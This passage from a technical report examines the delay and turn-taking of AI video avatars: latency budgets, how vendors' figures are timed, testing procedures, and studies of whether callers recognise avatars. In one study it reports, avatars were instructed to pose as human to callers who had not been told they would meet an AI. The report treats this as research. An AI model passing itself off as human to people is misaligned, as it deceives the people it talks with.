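This total is illustrative, because most of its terms are typical values rather than timings from one call. Agarwal and colleagues timed whole turns on Runway's avatar service, using synthesised speech in place of a caller, and found a median of 2.13 seconds. The fastest tenth took at most 1.45 seconds and the slowest tenth at least 3 seconds. The voice agent accounted for 1.42 seconds of the median and Runway's video pipeline for 0.49. In both the illustrative total and these measurements, the voice agent accounts for roughly two thirds of the wait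 and the face for about a quarter. Some commercial avatars are slower, with a mean delay of 3.79 seconds in one set of recorded calls.

A faster language model alone would not make this kind of avatar answer as quickly as a person. Even if the first token took no time, the total in the table would still be 1,107 milliseconds, more than twice the average gap between speakers on Zoom.

The language model's term has also grown. The 2025 edition of the guide allowed 350 milliseconds for the first token, with every other term the same, and recommended a target of 800 milliseconds from the end of the user's speech to the start of the agent's. Kravtsov and colleagues report a target of 1,500 milliseconds in the 2026 revision. Newer models that reason before answering probably explain part of the change.

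### Steps that overlap and steps that wait

The language model, the synthesiser and the face model can run at the same time once the reply has begun, but not at the start, because the synthesiser needs words from the language model before it can produce speech.

*How Voice Agents Work*, a guide from the vendor Picovoice, describes the exception, an agent that starts preparing its answer before the caller has finished speaking. If the agent guesses the rest of the sentence correctly, much of the 650 milliseconds passes during the caller's turn.

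Most of the face's 454-millisecond delay comes from scheduling. AVTR-1 works in cycles of 200 milliseconds, so the first piece of speech waited an average of 110 milliseconds for the next cycle. The software then put an average of 45 milliseconds of silence in front of pieces too short to fill the window. The speech waited one more full cycle because the face model needs the audio that comes next. Finally, the software starts drawing about 100 milliseconds before it has to send the first frame. Only this last wait depends on how fast the chip draws. Runway's face model is about 370 times larger than AVTR-1's, but its pipeline took 493 milliseconds, only 39 more.

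Overlapping more of the work can lengthen the delay. Agarwal and colleagues ran StreamDiffusionV2, an open video system, on the same four chips that serve one Runway call. It produced 30 frames per second at 512 by 512 pixels, which is fast enough for live video. But each piece of video passed through all four chips in turn and came out an estimated 2.2 seconds after it went in. When the system processed each piece in one pass instead of four, it ran at 57 frames per second with a delay of 0.34 seconds. A frame rate high enough for a live call therefore doesn't guarantee a short delay.

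### Wan-Streamer's single model

An end-to-end model shortens the total delay by combining stages. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API*, every hand-off in a voice agent assembled from separate models adds latency. *Wan-Streamer v0.1*, from Alibaba, avoids these hand-offs for video as well, and works in units of 160 milliseconds that each hold four video frames.

Alibaba's engineers run the model on two graphics chips. The "thinker" perceives the caller, handles language and turns finished units into sound and picture. The "performer" does nothing but generate new units in compressed form. Suppose the caller finishes the word "small" during one unit:

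1. The thinker encodes that unit of the caller's sound and video, runs a short language step and updates the model's record of the conversation.
2. It sends the update to the performer and collects the unit that the performer has just finished, which belongs to the previous step.
3. The thinker decompresses that earlier unit and sends it to the caller. Meanwhile, the performer generates the next one from the updated record.
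4. At the next exchange, the performer hands over the new unit, and the thinker decompresses it and sends it out. This is the first unit that can respond to the end of "small".

The avatar keeps pace with the call as long as the performer's work and the exchange between the chips fit within 160 milliseconds. The delay is longer, at about 200 milliseconds, because one unit has to go through all the stages of perceiving, updating, generating and decompressing. Alibaba's engineers add 350 milliseconds for the network in both directions, for a total of about 550 milliseconds.

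The first version's picture was only 192 by 336 pixels, so its speed might have depended on the low resolution. *Wan-Streamer v0.2* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raised the resolution to 640 by 368 and kept the delay at about 200 milliseconds. The new resolution is still below the 720p that the Manifold question required.

### Is 550 milliseconds as fast as a person on Zoom?

Wan-Streamer's 550-millisecond response delay is about 60 to 75 milliseconds longer than the average Zoom gaps between turns in Boland's study (487) and Xia's (477), and a caller would probably not notice the difference. But these figures measure different things, and correcting for that could change either Wan-Streamer's figure or the Zoom averages by more than that difference.

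Alibaba starts timing when a complete 160-millisecond unit has reached the thinker. The caller may stop talking anywhere in that unit, so the 550-millisecond total leaves out an average wait of about 80 milliseconds. The 350 milliseconds for the network are a generous allowance, not a measurement. The equivalent rows in the AVTR-1 table add up to 203 milliseconds, which would reduce Wan-Streamer's total to about 400 milliseconds.

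The measurement ends when the corresponding unit of the avatar's behaviour is ready, even if that unit shows a nod or a silent, listening face. Wan-Streamer learns from recorded conversations when to start speaking, so it has no separate endpointing step. If it stays quiet for another half second in case the caller has more to say, the caller waits that half second in addition to the 550 milliseconds.

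The human gaps include all of a person's hesitation, but they may not include the time the answer takes to travel back. If that takes 30 to 70 milliseconds, Xia's 477-millisecond gap would be roughly 510 to 550 milliseconds for the person waiting.

Wan-Streamer's 550 milliseconds is therefore closer to a reaction time than to a gap between turns. A model that listens continuously could learn to predict the end of a sentence, as people do, and its gaps could then be shorter than 550 milliseconds. They could also be longer if it waits through the caller's pauses. A forecaster needs timings from the caller's last sound to the avatar's first before treating the model as equal to a person on Zoom.

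### What published figures actually time

Agarwal and colleagues timed the same avatar service in four ways and got four medians:

| Clock starts when... | Clock stops when... | Median |
|---|---|---|
| a piece of speech reaches the face model | its frames are ready on the server | 293 ms |
| the voice agent produces its first sound | the first speaking frame leaves the server | 493 ms |
| the voice agent sends its first sound | the avatar's voice reaches a viewer | 557 ms |
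| the caller stops speaking | the avatar's voice reaches the caller | 2,130 ms |

Only the last of these is response latency, but a company could truthfully advertise any of them as its latency, and the longest is seven times the shortest.

Alibaba's engineers found that sources timed different things when they compared Wan-Streamer with its rivals, so their tables list what each source measured. Some sources time the first packet, when speech starts to leave the model. Qwen3-Omni's fastest first-packet figure is 234 milliseconds, which excludes network delay and the time to render a face. Others time the first video frame. LiveTalk, an avatar system, has a first-frame latency of 0.33 seconds, but Agarwal and colleagues list its latency per turn as 1.16 seconds. VASA-1, which animates a portrait from speech, runs at 40 frames per second with a delay of 170 milliseconds, but that excludes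 the time other systems need to process the user's speech and generate a spoken reply.

The same confusion affects voice-only systems. Hume, a voice AI company, reports a response time under 300 milliseconds for its EVI 3 model, but measured 0.9 to 1.4 seconds in its own test of the web app. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's engineers found official response times of 232 and 320 milliseconds, about 500 milliseconds to the first sound from the API, and a voice-to-voice target of about 800 milliseconds.

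A delay figure can lose its definition when later work reuses it. *Chat with AI* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) treats GPT-4o's 232 milliseconds as the minimum computing time and subtracts it from a 300-millisecond target, which leaves 68 milliseconds for the network. Alibaba's engineers warn that GPT-4o's published figures mix the model's time with endpointing and network time. If the 232 milliseconds already include some network time, the paper counts that part twice. Its target is also stricter than what people manage on Zoom.

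Vendors' pages are useful mainly for finding original measurements. Picovoice, for example, cites the ten-language study of response times for a median gap of about 200 milliseconds, but that figure is close to the study's mean and double its median. ByteDance reports that its Seeduplex voice model detects the end of speech about 250 milliseconds sooner than its predecessor, but this improvement can't be converted into a response latency without the starting figure. *Voice AI & Voice Agents* offers a charitable explanation for short vendor figures: a provider can easily time its own model but cannot easily see the caller's device and connection. When a vendor doesn't say which events start and stop the timer, a forecaster should treat the number as a minimum for the caller's wait.

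### The network and the telephone guidance

Recommendation G.114 of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, gives guidance on one-way delay, the time speech takes to get from one person's mouth to the other's ear. Most calls feel fully interactive when this delay is below 150 milliseconds, and network planners should generally not exceed 400. This fits the British video consultations, where a one-way lag of around 100 milliseconds barely disturbed turn-taking and a lag of 700 regularly did.

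These limits don't apply to an avatar's response latency, which also includes the time to compose an answer. Nygate (2026), in *Mouth-to-Ear Response Latency for Conversational Voice Systems*, points out that a system can satisfy G.114 in both directions and still take ten times as long to respond. Nygate's document is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an adopted standard. G.114 applies only to the two network terms. The AVTR-1 budget has 114 milliseconds in and 89 out, both within the stricter limit. Wan-Streamer's allowance of 350 milliseconds averages 175 each way, slightly over that limit.

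A poor choice of connection can add more delay than the avatar's face does. *A Low-Latency Interactive System for Real-Time Video Understanding Based on VLMs* (2026) compares two kinds of connection to the same server software, timing answers to spoken questions from the moment the user's speech ended on the user's device. Over WebRTC, the usual technology for browser video calls, the first audible answer came after 1.26 to 1.53 seconds. Over an older streaming method, it came after 1.88 to 2.16 seconds, about 0.6 seconds later.

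Packet loss also adds delay. Wu and colleagues sent video for more than 11 hours over a simulated connection with a one-way delay of 30 milliseconds. Frames took longer to arrive as packet loss rose, because the sender had to resend missing packets. Higher picture quality increased the delay even when the connection had capacity to spare, since a frame split into more packets is more likely to lose one. Wu and colleagues assumed that the AI would reply only in sound or text, so they focused mostly on the caller's upload. An avatar sends video back, so packet loss can delay its answer as well.

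### A procedure for timing an avatar

Ideally, an outside tester, with the operator's permission, measures the delay at the caller's end, in both sound and picture. The steps below adapt Nygate's voice-only method to video calls with an avatar.

1. Play recorded questions into the call, and find the last sound of each recording beforehand. Nygate rules out a live speech detector for this, because the detector's own hesitation is part of the delay.
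2. On the same computer, record what reaches the headphones and the screen, so that one clock times everything. Note separately when the first sustained sound arrives and when the mouth first moves to speak. Viewers can detect a mismatch when the sound leads the picture by about 45 milliseconds or trails it by 125.
3. Start looking for the answer only after any greeting has ended. In one of Nygate's test recordings, the software mistook the greeting for the reply and reported −2,085 milliseconds when the true figure was 900.
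4. Test the equipment on a dummy avatar with a known delay. Agarwal and colleagues set theirs to 300 milliseconds and measured 412, so they knew that their set-up added 112.
5. Ask easy questions, hard questions and questions that need a database or web search, over both a good connection and one with added packet loss.
6. Note which turn of the call each timing comes from, and keep first turns separate, because a system may be slower while it starts up.
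7. For each reply, record the first sound, the start of continuous speech and the first word that answers the question.
8. Report the median, the 95th percentile (the time that the slowest 5% of replies exceed), the number of turns and the number discarded.

The call should be long enough to resemble a real one. Daily's *Benchmarking LLMs for Voice Agent Use Cases* describes a test of about 30 turns, or five to ten minutes, in which the model has background documents and half a dozen tools. *τ-Voice* and Hugging Face's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* simulate callers who give the agent jobs to complete, which a small-talk test would omit. Hugging Face's list of problems to look for includes delays that make callers repeat themselves or give up.

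Measuring the slowest 5% of replies takes many turns, because 5% of 20 turns is a single reply. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 51 turns, and Kravtsov and colleagues used ten exchanges per voice agent. These samples are enough for a rough median but give little information about the longest waits. A few hundred turns would give a usable 95th percentile.

Step 7 separates silence from filler, such as a quick "hmm" before the answer. Under Nygate's rule, if the two seconds after the first sound contain a pause longer than 150 milliseconds, the tester also reports when the last unbroken stretch of speech began. In the sample report that illustrates the draft's format, this raises the median only from 796 to 802 milliseconds, but the 95th percentile from 1,043 to 1,419. The rule misses filler that runs smoothly into the answer, such as "That's a really good question, and I'm glad you asked".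 The tester should therefore also mark the first word of substance by ear, although two listeners may disagree on which word that is.

Response latency can also look normal while a bad connection disrupts the call. When a frame is late, both the AVTR-1 software and Runway's service hold the picture and the voice until it arrives. A delay in the middle of a reply then appears as a freeze, so the tester should record the number and length of freezes separately from response latency.

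### Reasoning longer without answering later

A model that reasons before it speaks can give better answers, but the caller waits while it reasons. According to BestHub's *How GPT‑Realtime‑2 Leverages GPT‑5‑Level Reasoning to Redefine Voice AI Architecture*, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 voice model produces its first sound after 1.12 seconds at its lowest reasoning setting and 2.33 seconds at a high one. This is a secondary source, so the exact values need checking against OpenAI's own tests. If they are right, the extra reasoning adds 1.2 seconds, more than twice what the face adds in either AVTR-1 or Runway's service. Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* (2025) covers only the baseline delay, to which complex reasoning and tool use add more, so an avatar that matches a vendor's baseline in small talk can be seconds slower on a question about fares.

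Developers can fill the wait by having GPT-Realtime-2 say a short phrase such as "let me check that" while it uses a tool, as iClarified's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Realtime-2 to Power Smarter Voice Apps* (2026) describes. This shortens the time to the first sound but not the time to the answer.

Another approach is to split the work between two models. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes GPT-Live, which OpenAI released on July 8, 2026. A full-duplex voice model runs the conversation and passes harder questions to a reasoning model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live*, the voice model can keep talking with the user while the reasoning model works, and it brings the result into the conversation when it is ready. OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live* explains that reasoning and tool use happen off the live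 path, so they do not interrupt the audio.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Live-1 at its high reasoning setting scored 84.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 45.3% for the older voice mode, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. This shows that a quick voice can now come with strong answers, but the scores don't measure how long those answers took, and part of the gain comes from a better model behind the voice. Using separate models to talk and think also has a drawback that GPQA doesn't measure, since the talking model may make a claim that the slower one then contradicts.

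Adding a face to such a voice brings back some of the delay. AVTR-1's software adds at least 305 milliseconds to any speech that passes through it, including a quick "mm-hm". The voice agent must also signal to the software when each stretch of speech starts. If the agent sends one continuous stream instead, Kravtsov and colleagues' upper limit on the added delay no longer holds.

How much slow answers matter depends on how often they occur. Suppose an avatar replies in 0.6 seconds to nine questions in ten and takes 3 seconds over the tenth because it has to look something up. Its median delay is 0.6 seconds and its 95th percentile is 3 seconds, so it can appear as fast as a person or far too slow, depending on which figure the vendor publishes. Callers may tolerate the slow answers better than the 95th percentile suggests, because people also take longer over hard questions and hedged replies.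 A three-second pause is less odd when the avatar is checking a table of fares than when it is only answering "yes".

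## Test whether the avatar takes turns as people do

Response latency measures only how quickly the avatar answers once the caller has finished, so a fast avatar can still be bad at listening and at handling pauses and interruptions. Nvidia's voice model PersonaPlex answered after an average of 0.07 seconds, faster than most people do, but it also started talking in 58% of the pauses in the middle of a caller's turn (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026, *PersonaPlex*).

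### What to count

Most tests of such systems check when the system starts and when it stops, as *SoulX-Duplug* (2026) points out. Five measures cover both, and also what the avatar does while it listens:

- The false cut-in rate is the share of pauses within the caller's turn in which the system starts to answer.
- The missed turn-end rate is the share of finished turns that get no answer before a deadline, such as three seconds.
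- Interruption latency is the time from the start of the caller's interruption to the last sound the avatar makes before giving way, as the caller hears it.
- The false stop rate is the share of the caller's listening signals, such as "mm-hm", that make the avatar stop talking.
- The rate and timing of the avatar's own listening signals are the number of nods and "mm-hm"s per minute of the caller's speech, and how closely their placing matches people's.

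A tester needs to measure both false cut-ins and missed turn ends, because an avatar that never spoke would have a false cut-in rate of zero but miss every turn end.

### What a silence timer costs

Recordings of real conversation can show how many false cut-ins a longer silence timer prevents for the delay it adds to every answer. For *TurnBench*, Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) recorded 106 voice actors in 154 conversations, and three annotators labelled each conversation. The median pause within one person's talk was 0.51 seconds. When the other person answered without overlapping, the median gap was 0.38 seconds. An avatar that waits long enough to outlast half of the pauses therefore answers more slowly than a typical person.

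In a conversation of nearly 12 minutes, each speaker finished about 27 turns and paused mid-turn about 14 times. The table below combines these counts with the AVTR-1 budget, in which the steps other than endpointing and recognition take about 1.46 seconds. The table assumes that pause lengths are log-normally distributed around the measured median, with a standard deviation of 0.7 in the logarithm. That standard deviation is a guess, so only the 0.5-second row is closely based on data.

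| Timer | Pauses that outlast it | Wrong decisions per call | Wait for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 78% | 11 | 1.8 s |
| 0.5 s | 51% | 7 | 2.0 s |
| 0.8 s | 26% | 4 | 2.3 s |
| 1.2 s | 11% | 2 | 2.7 s |

Lengthening the timer from 0.3 to 1.2 seconds prevents about nine wrong decisions but adds 0.9 seconds to each of 27 answers, or about 24 seconds of extra silence in the call.

When the system wrongly decides that the caller has finished speaking, the caller doesn't always hear the mistake. Half of the pauses end within about half a second, and this avatar needs almost 1.5 seconds after the decision to produce a sound. By then the caller is often talking again. The system can drop the reply if it detects this, but otherwise the avatar talks over the caller.

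### Predicting who holds the floor

Some detectors that use more than silence predict who will hold the floor, or have the right to speak, over the next moments. One such model, Voice Activity Projection (VAP), learns from recorded conversations to predict when each speaker will be talking. It signals the end of a turn when the predicted chance that the current speaker will continue falls below a threshold.

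Jiang and colleagues tested 14 systems on their recordings. They counted the end of a turn as detected if the system reacted between 0.25 seconds before it and 3 seconds after it.

| System | Turn ends caught | False cut-ins | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, silence timer | 95.5% | 52.5% | 0.28 s |
| OpenAI, timer plus wording | 30.3% | 1.8% | 0.79 s |
| SmartTurn v3, turn-completion model | 75.2% | 4.7% | 1.02 s |
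| VAP, floor prediction | 84.5% | 5.5% | 0.37 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Live, complete voice system | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1.23 s |

Floor prediction was the best compromise. It would interrupt the caller about once per 12-minute call, compared with seven times for the silence timer, and it took less than a tenth of a second longer to decide. But it missed 15% of turn ends, so the avatar would leave the caller in silence about four times per call. Unlike the detectors' delays, the Gemini delay includes the time taken to compose the reply and the network delay.

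People did better than any of these systems. In smooth changes of speaker, the next person started a median of 151 milliseconds before the current speaker finished. This is consistent with the positive gaps in other studies, because 64% of speaker changes in these lively recordings overlapped.

Tavus, which sells avatars, says its floor-prediction model has a median latency of 55 milliseconds and that responses typically take 200 to 500 milliseconds. These speeds are hard to judge because Tavus gives no false cut-in rate with them. For example, the crudest detector Jiang and colleagues tried reacted a median of 117 milliseconds before the turn ended, because it fired at almost every dip in volume.

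### Voice models that listen while they speak

Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, learns when to talk the same way it learns what to say, without a separate detector. Every 80 milliseconds it takes in a slice of the caller's voice and predicts the next slice of its own text and speech, which can be silence. Its training used 7 million hours of audio, according to *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026).

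Full-Duplex-Bench, published in 2025 by Guan-Ting Lin and colleagues, is now the usual test for such models. Its first version plays 727 clips, of which 353 contain a pause, 119 a finished turn, 200 an interruption and 55 a stretch of talk that invites listening signals. According to *DiffuPlex* (2026), the delay runs from the end of the caller's speech to the model's first word. The table combines scores from Chen and colleagues, Roy and colleagues and *D2* (2026).

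| System | Cuts in, synthetic pauses | Cuts in, recorded pauses | Answers a finished turn | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 99% | 98% | 94% | 0.27 s |
| PersonaPlex, research version | 58% | 66% | 99% | 0.07 s |
| PersonaPlex, released version | 36% | 43% | 91% | 0.17 s |
| D2 | 79% | no figure | 99% | 0.52 s |
| Chen and colleagues' model | 17% | 27% | almost 100% | 0.44 s |
| Gemini Live 2.0 | 26% | 31% | 66% | 1.30 s |
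| GPT-Realtime | 1% | 12% | 100% | 1.47 s |

Moshi answered fast mainly because it hardly ever waited. It stopped talking at every interruption, but a language model rated the relevance of what it said next at 0.8 out of 5. Nvidia built PersonaPlex by training Moshi further on synthetic dialogues. For the released version, it added 1,217 hours of real telephone calls and changed the synthetic voices, after which the model interrupted less but missed the end of more turns. D2, from October 2026, answers nearly every finished turn but also starts talking during about four in five pauses. In the same comparison, BayLing-Duplex stays silent through 72% of pauses but takes 5.6 seconds to answer.

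Chen and colleagues' model is the best evidence that a system can respond quickly and still wait for the speaker to finish. They left an existing language model unchanged and trained small add-ons to it, so that every 80 milliseconds it produces a word fragment or a timing mark. Rules limit its choices at each step. While the model is silent, for example, it can only stay silent or start its turn. The main training took about 30 hours on one graphics chip, not counting data generation, so other teams could reproduce the method with little computing. The model is weaker on content, scoring 2.7 out of 5 for relevance after an interruption, against 4.2 for the research version of PersonaPlex.

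The hosted systems in the last two rows appear to wait their turn partly because they are slow. Delay had a similar effect on a newer system, GPT-Live, in *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which played the same synthetic callers to seven voice systems. In one test, the callers paused for 1.5 seconds in the middle of a sentence. Judged by what the caller would hear, GPT-Live waited through 23 of 30 such pauses, and its overall timing score of 86% was the highest of the seven. Timestamps from GPT-Live's server made it possible to subtract about 1.5 seconds of network and buffering delay. After this correction, the model spoke during 28 of the 30 pauses, and its score fell to 56%. The delay had pushed most of its early starts past the end of the pause.

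Two things may exaggerate the fall. The researchers had told the model to correct grammar on request, and some of what it said in the pauses was correction no one had requested. They also failed any answer that began more than 50 milliseconds before the caller finished, though people often start that early. Still, a faster connection could make an avatar's turn-taking worse, so a forecaster can't assume that today's turn-taking scores will hold when the delay is shorter.

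The same experiment shows how an avatar could pass a pause test and still talk over the caller. The test counts a failure only when the reply begins during the pause. A simulated cascaded pipeline with a half-second timer replied 1.2 seconds after each silence began and failed all 30 pauses. Adding an AVTR-1 face would delay the reply by about 0.45 seconds, to 1.65 seconds. The system would then pass because its reply would start just after the caller resumed.

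### Stopping when the caller interrupts

To know when to stop talking, an avatar has to detect that the user is starting a turn, which is the reverse of endpointing. The first sound of an interruption is indistinguishable from that of "mm-hm". An avatar that stops at once will therefore stop for both, and waiting to tell them apart makes it talk over real interruptions for longer.

In Jiang and colleagues' test, OpenAI's silence-based detector flagged interruptions after a median of 184 milliseconds, but it also responded to 46% of listening signals and noises. VAP responded to only 11% of them but took 994 milliseconds to flag interruptions. The two people in each recorded conversation together gave about 4.3 listening signals per minute, or about 2.2 each. At those rates, OpenAI's detector would make the avatar stop wrongly about once a minute, and VAP would do so about once every four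 minutes.

The face then adds more delay because some speech is already in the pipeline. Kravtsov and colleagues calculated that AVTR-1 takes between 305 and 505 milliseconds to fall silent after the voice agent signals it to stop, and they measured averages of 363 and 393 milliseconds with two commercial voice agents. Adding the network delays from their latency budget gives an interruption latency of roughly 0.76 seconds with the fast detector and 1.6 seconds with VAP.

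That may already be fast enough, since people who lost the floor to an interruption in Jiang and colleagues' recordings kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds before stopping. Distinguishing interruptions from other sounds looks harder. In the second version of Full-Duplex-Bench, which adds overlapping voices, OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime stopped within about a quarter of a second of an interruption, but it also responded to 91% of remarks the user made to somebody else and to 93% of background speech. Gemini Live kept talking through 99% of the remarks to somebody else, but it responded to only a third of real interruptions. Both are older models, but GPT-Live and the current Gemini Live yielded to every interruption in He and colleagues' test.

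A detector can also use the meaning of the interruption. *HiThink Turn* (2026) describes a module that stops the system as soon as the caller's first few words make the purpose clear. The module raised the success rate from 89% to 98% and cut the average decision time from 3.4 to 1.3 seconds.

### A face that listens

Many avatar faces take only the avatar's own speech as input, so they have nothing to react to while the caller talks. *VideoFDB* (Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial faces of this kind, from Anam and Keyframe, on clips from real video calls. Both used the same Gemini voice. A language model scored the results from 0 to 5. The avatars scored about 3.5 for fluency, against 4.4 for the people in the original calls. For nods, smiles and other cues, they scored 1.7 and 1.1, against 3.2 for people. Their median reaction times were 2.8 and 3.5 seconds, against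 0.9 for people.

A separate face model can also take the caller's voice as an input, as AVTR-1 does, so Mazumdar and colleagues go too far in concluding that a face added to a voice system cannot supply these cues. Tavus says its Phoenix-4 face also signals attention while it listens.

An avatar can move plausibly while listening without responding to the speaker. Kravtsov and colleagues predicted a listener's movements from the listener's own past behaviour and the speaker's movements, then checked whether adding the speaker's voice improved the prediction. Adding the voice helped for real listeners, AVTR-1 and two similar models, but not for four face generators that never received the speaker's voice. Those four still ranked highest on most of the usual measures of listening motion. Even for real listeners, the improvement was less than a hundredth of one percent, so the test can show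 whether a face responds at all, but not whether a caller would notice.

Two systems from 2026 add movement to existing speech models. *DyaPlex* (Nagano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a movement model to PersonaPlex. Every 80 milliseconds, the model predicts the avatar's movements from the caller's movements and voice, so a nod from the caller can affect the avatar's posture while neither is speaking. It was trained on 4,000 hours of two-person conversation. Because DyaPlex leaves PersonaPlex's speech model unchanged, the avatar probably interrupts callers as PersonaPlex does. *Integrating Facial Generation into Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) does something similar for Moshi, adding lip, face and head movement.

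*BASE* (Yang, Jiang and Liao, 2026) describes software that controls the avatar's body separately from its voice. The software uses only the caller's microphone audio and the voice model's speech, so it worked with five voice systems without retraining. It starts a listening posture 0.15 seconds after the caller begins speaking and stops the avatar a median of 0.28 seconds after an interruption begins. The listening movements don't yet depend on what the caller says. Both BASE and DyaPlex move three-dimensional figures, so neither shows that a photographic face can do the same on a video call.

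Voice models also differ in how often they say "mm-hm". Full-Duplex-Bench's rates work out at 0.4 such signals per minute for GPT-Realtime, 2.5 for the released PersonaPlex and 4.4 for Chen and colleagues' model, close to the human rate of 4.3. The models' timing matches people's less well. On a scale from 0 (the signals fall where people's do) to 1 (no overlap), Chen and colleagues' model scores 0.75 and GPT-Realtime 0.98.

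A persuasive call may need fewer of these signals than small talk. Jiang and colleagues' actors gave 5.2 a minute in casual conversation and 3.1 when they argued. Interruptions were more frequent in the arguments, at about 2.5 a minute against 2.1, but every interruption detector made fewer false stops there.

### A short test with scripted callers

A tester can use the same recording set-up as for response latency, with the operator's permission, and play these scripts into the call:

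| Script | What to play | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | A sentence with 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds of silence in the middle | The avatar answers half a question, talks over the second half, or drops its listening pose |
| Finished turn | The same sentences without the silence | No answer within three seconds |
| Interruption | "No, wait, she hates restaurants", three seconds into a long answer | The avatar carries on, or stops and then resumes the old list |
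| Listening signal | "Yeah" or "mm-hm", two seconds into an answer | The avatar stops or starts its answer again |
| Echo and other voices | The avatar's own voice at low volume, then a television or a remark to someone else in the room | The avatar falls silent mid-sentence although nobody has interrupted |
| Long story | A minute of uninterrupted talk | The face freezes, or the avatar takes the floor |

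In Yang and colleagues' trials, BASE stopped for all ten real interruptions and for none of 15 bursts of white noise. It also stopped for all five "yeah"s, and in 10 of 15 trials with an echo of its own voice. It held its listening pose through every half-second pause but through none of the longer ones, because the software ends the caller's turn after 700 milliseconds of silence. The voice model mostly stayed quiet during those longer pauses, so an audio recording alone would not have shown the change of pose.

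For the long story, the tester can show viewers the avatar's listening video paired with the story the caller told and with a different one. If viewers can't tell which pairing is real, the nods probably don't depend on the caller.

Five trials of each script are too few to conclude that an avatar takes turns as people do. With no failures in five trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, while no failures in 30 lowers the upper limit to about 10%. The tester should also test a few people with the same scripts over the same connection. The real people in Mazumdar and colleagues' clips reacted with the expected timing only 78% of the time, so an avatar that fails one script in five may do no worse than a person.

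## Estimate how much delay makes the avatar seem less human

The effect of delay depends on how convincing the rest of the avatar is. A caller can recognise an avatar by its face, voice, wording or timing, so a late answer makes almost no difference if the face has already given the avatar away, but it may expose an avatar that is otherwise convincing. Most of the avatars that researchers have tested so far were not convincing enough for delay to matter.

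### What callers noticed in 200 avatar calls

Barrington and colleagues paid 200 people to join a video call with what they described as a study representative, without telling them beforehand that they would be talking to an AI. The representative was an avatar from Tavus or HeyGen, instructed to present itself as human and lead the conversation. Callers spent at least ten minutes chatting with it, sitting a mock interview for a teaching job, planning a birthday party or making up a story with it.

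The avatars took an average of 3.79 seconds to answer, about eight times as long as people on Zoom. Individual waits ranged from 0.01 to 36.58 seconds. A few very long waits can raise an average, so the typical wait was probably shorter than 3.79 seconds.

After the call, 80.5% of the callers said they had realised within 10 seconds that they were talking to an AI, and another 13% within 30 seconds. Two said they had never realised. Callers also described in their own words what had given the avatar away, and the researchers sorted these answers with the help of a language model. Unnatural movement made up 18.0% of the cues, the voice 16.1%, odd facial expressions 11.3%, a too-perfect appearance 11.1% and poor lip movements 9.5%. Slow or awkward timing made up 6.6%, the same as head bobbing. The voice category included speech that lacked natural pauses, so it may contain some complaints about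 timing.

Most callers had probably decided whether the avatar was human before they had waited for an answer, so these results are weak evidence that callers barely mind a delay of nearly four seconds. The avatar opened each call, and the sample greeting for the party planner is 67 words long. At the avatars' average speaking rate of about 153 words a minute, it lasts 26 seconds, so someone who recognised the avatar within 10 seconds was probably still listening to the greeting. One caller in this group did complain that it was "super laggy", so some lag must have shown early. Instant answers would not have stopped the callers who recognised the avatars this early. For the same reason, the 6.6% is a poor guide to how much delay would harm an avatar with a convincing face.

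The 80.5% figure is also less reliable than it looks. Before asking any questions, the researchers told the callers that they had just talked to an AI. They then asked how long it had taken them to realise this, with "I did not realize" as the last of seven options. Few people like to admit that a machine fooled them, so some callers may have remembered noticing earlier than they did. The study also had no comparison group that talked to a real person under the same conditions. A better test would mix real people in with the avatars and ask "human or machine?" before revealing anything.

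The most common rating callers gave the face, the voice and the conversation was still "quite realistic", though the face got the largest share of bad ratings. Estimating the pass rate from these ratings would have given a badly wrong forecast, because people can find an avatar realistic and still be sure it is an avatar.

The avatars ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 4, with stock faces and voices. Barrington and colleagues ask readers to treat the recordings as a benchmark of their time. They did not report whether callers recognised slower avatars sooner, which would have tested the effect of delay directly.

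### Voices with human gaps still fail

Li and colleagues removed delay from the comparison by evening out the pauses in their recordings. In these, 28 people talked with nine voice systems for 20 to 60 seconds. They also discarded many of the human conversations that contained interruptions, because many of the systems could not yet interrupt that way. In an online game, 397 people then made 2,968 judgements.

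No system passed. Pass rates ranged from 0.07 for Qwen3 to 0.31 for Kimi K1.5, both in English. GPT-4o reached 0.26 in English and 0.23 in Chinese, while real people reached 0.87 in English and 0.70 in Chinese.

The same experiment includes a stronger test of timing, in which Li and colleagues made conversations entirely from synthetic speech. They took some of the scripts from real conversations and lightly edited them, cloned the human speakers' voices, and left 180 to 230 milliseconds between turns, which is close to the commonly cited human gap. These conversations passed as human between 26% and 38% of the time, depending on the speech model and the language. Even with human timing, human-sounding scripts and cloned human voices, they passed only about half as often as conversations between people.

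To find out why, Li and colleagues had annotators rate the recordings on 18 features. The voice systems came close to people on logic and remembering what the other speaker had said. They did badly on rhythm, intonation and stress. They also rarely said "um" or took an audible breath, and they agreed, thanked and apologised too much. Responding faster would not fix these problems.

Human-length gaps are therefore not enough for a system to pass as human, but because the pauses were evened out, the experiment cannot show whether such gaps are necessary. The judges were also listening to someone else's conversation, so they never had to wait for a reply themselves. Li and colleagues found no clear trend with clip length, but their longest clips lasted only a minute. The systems date from 2025.

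In the same study, players who knew AI best judged 78.8% of the recordings correctly, compared with 64.2% for those who knew it least. If that gap comes from experience, a given avatar will pass as human less often as the public gets used to avatars.

### Typed conversation, where machines already pass

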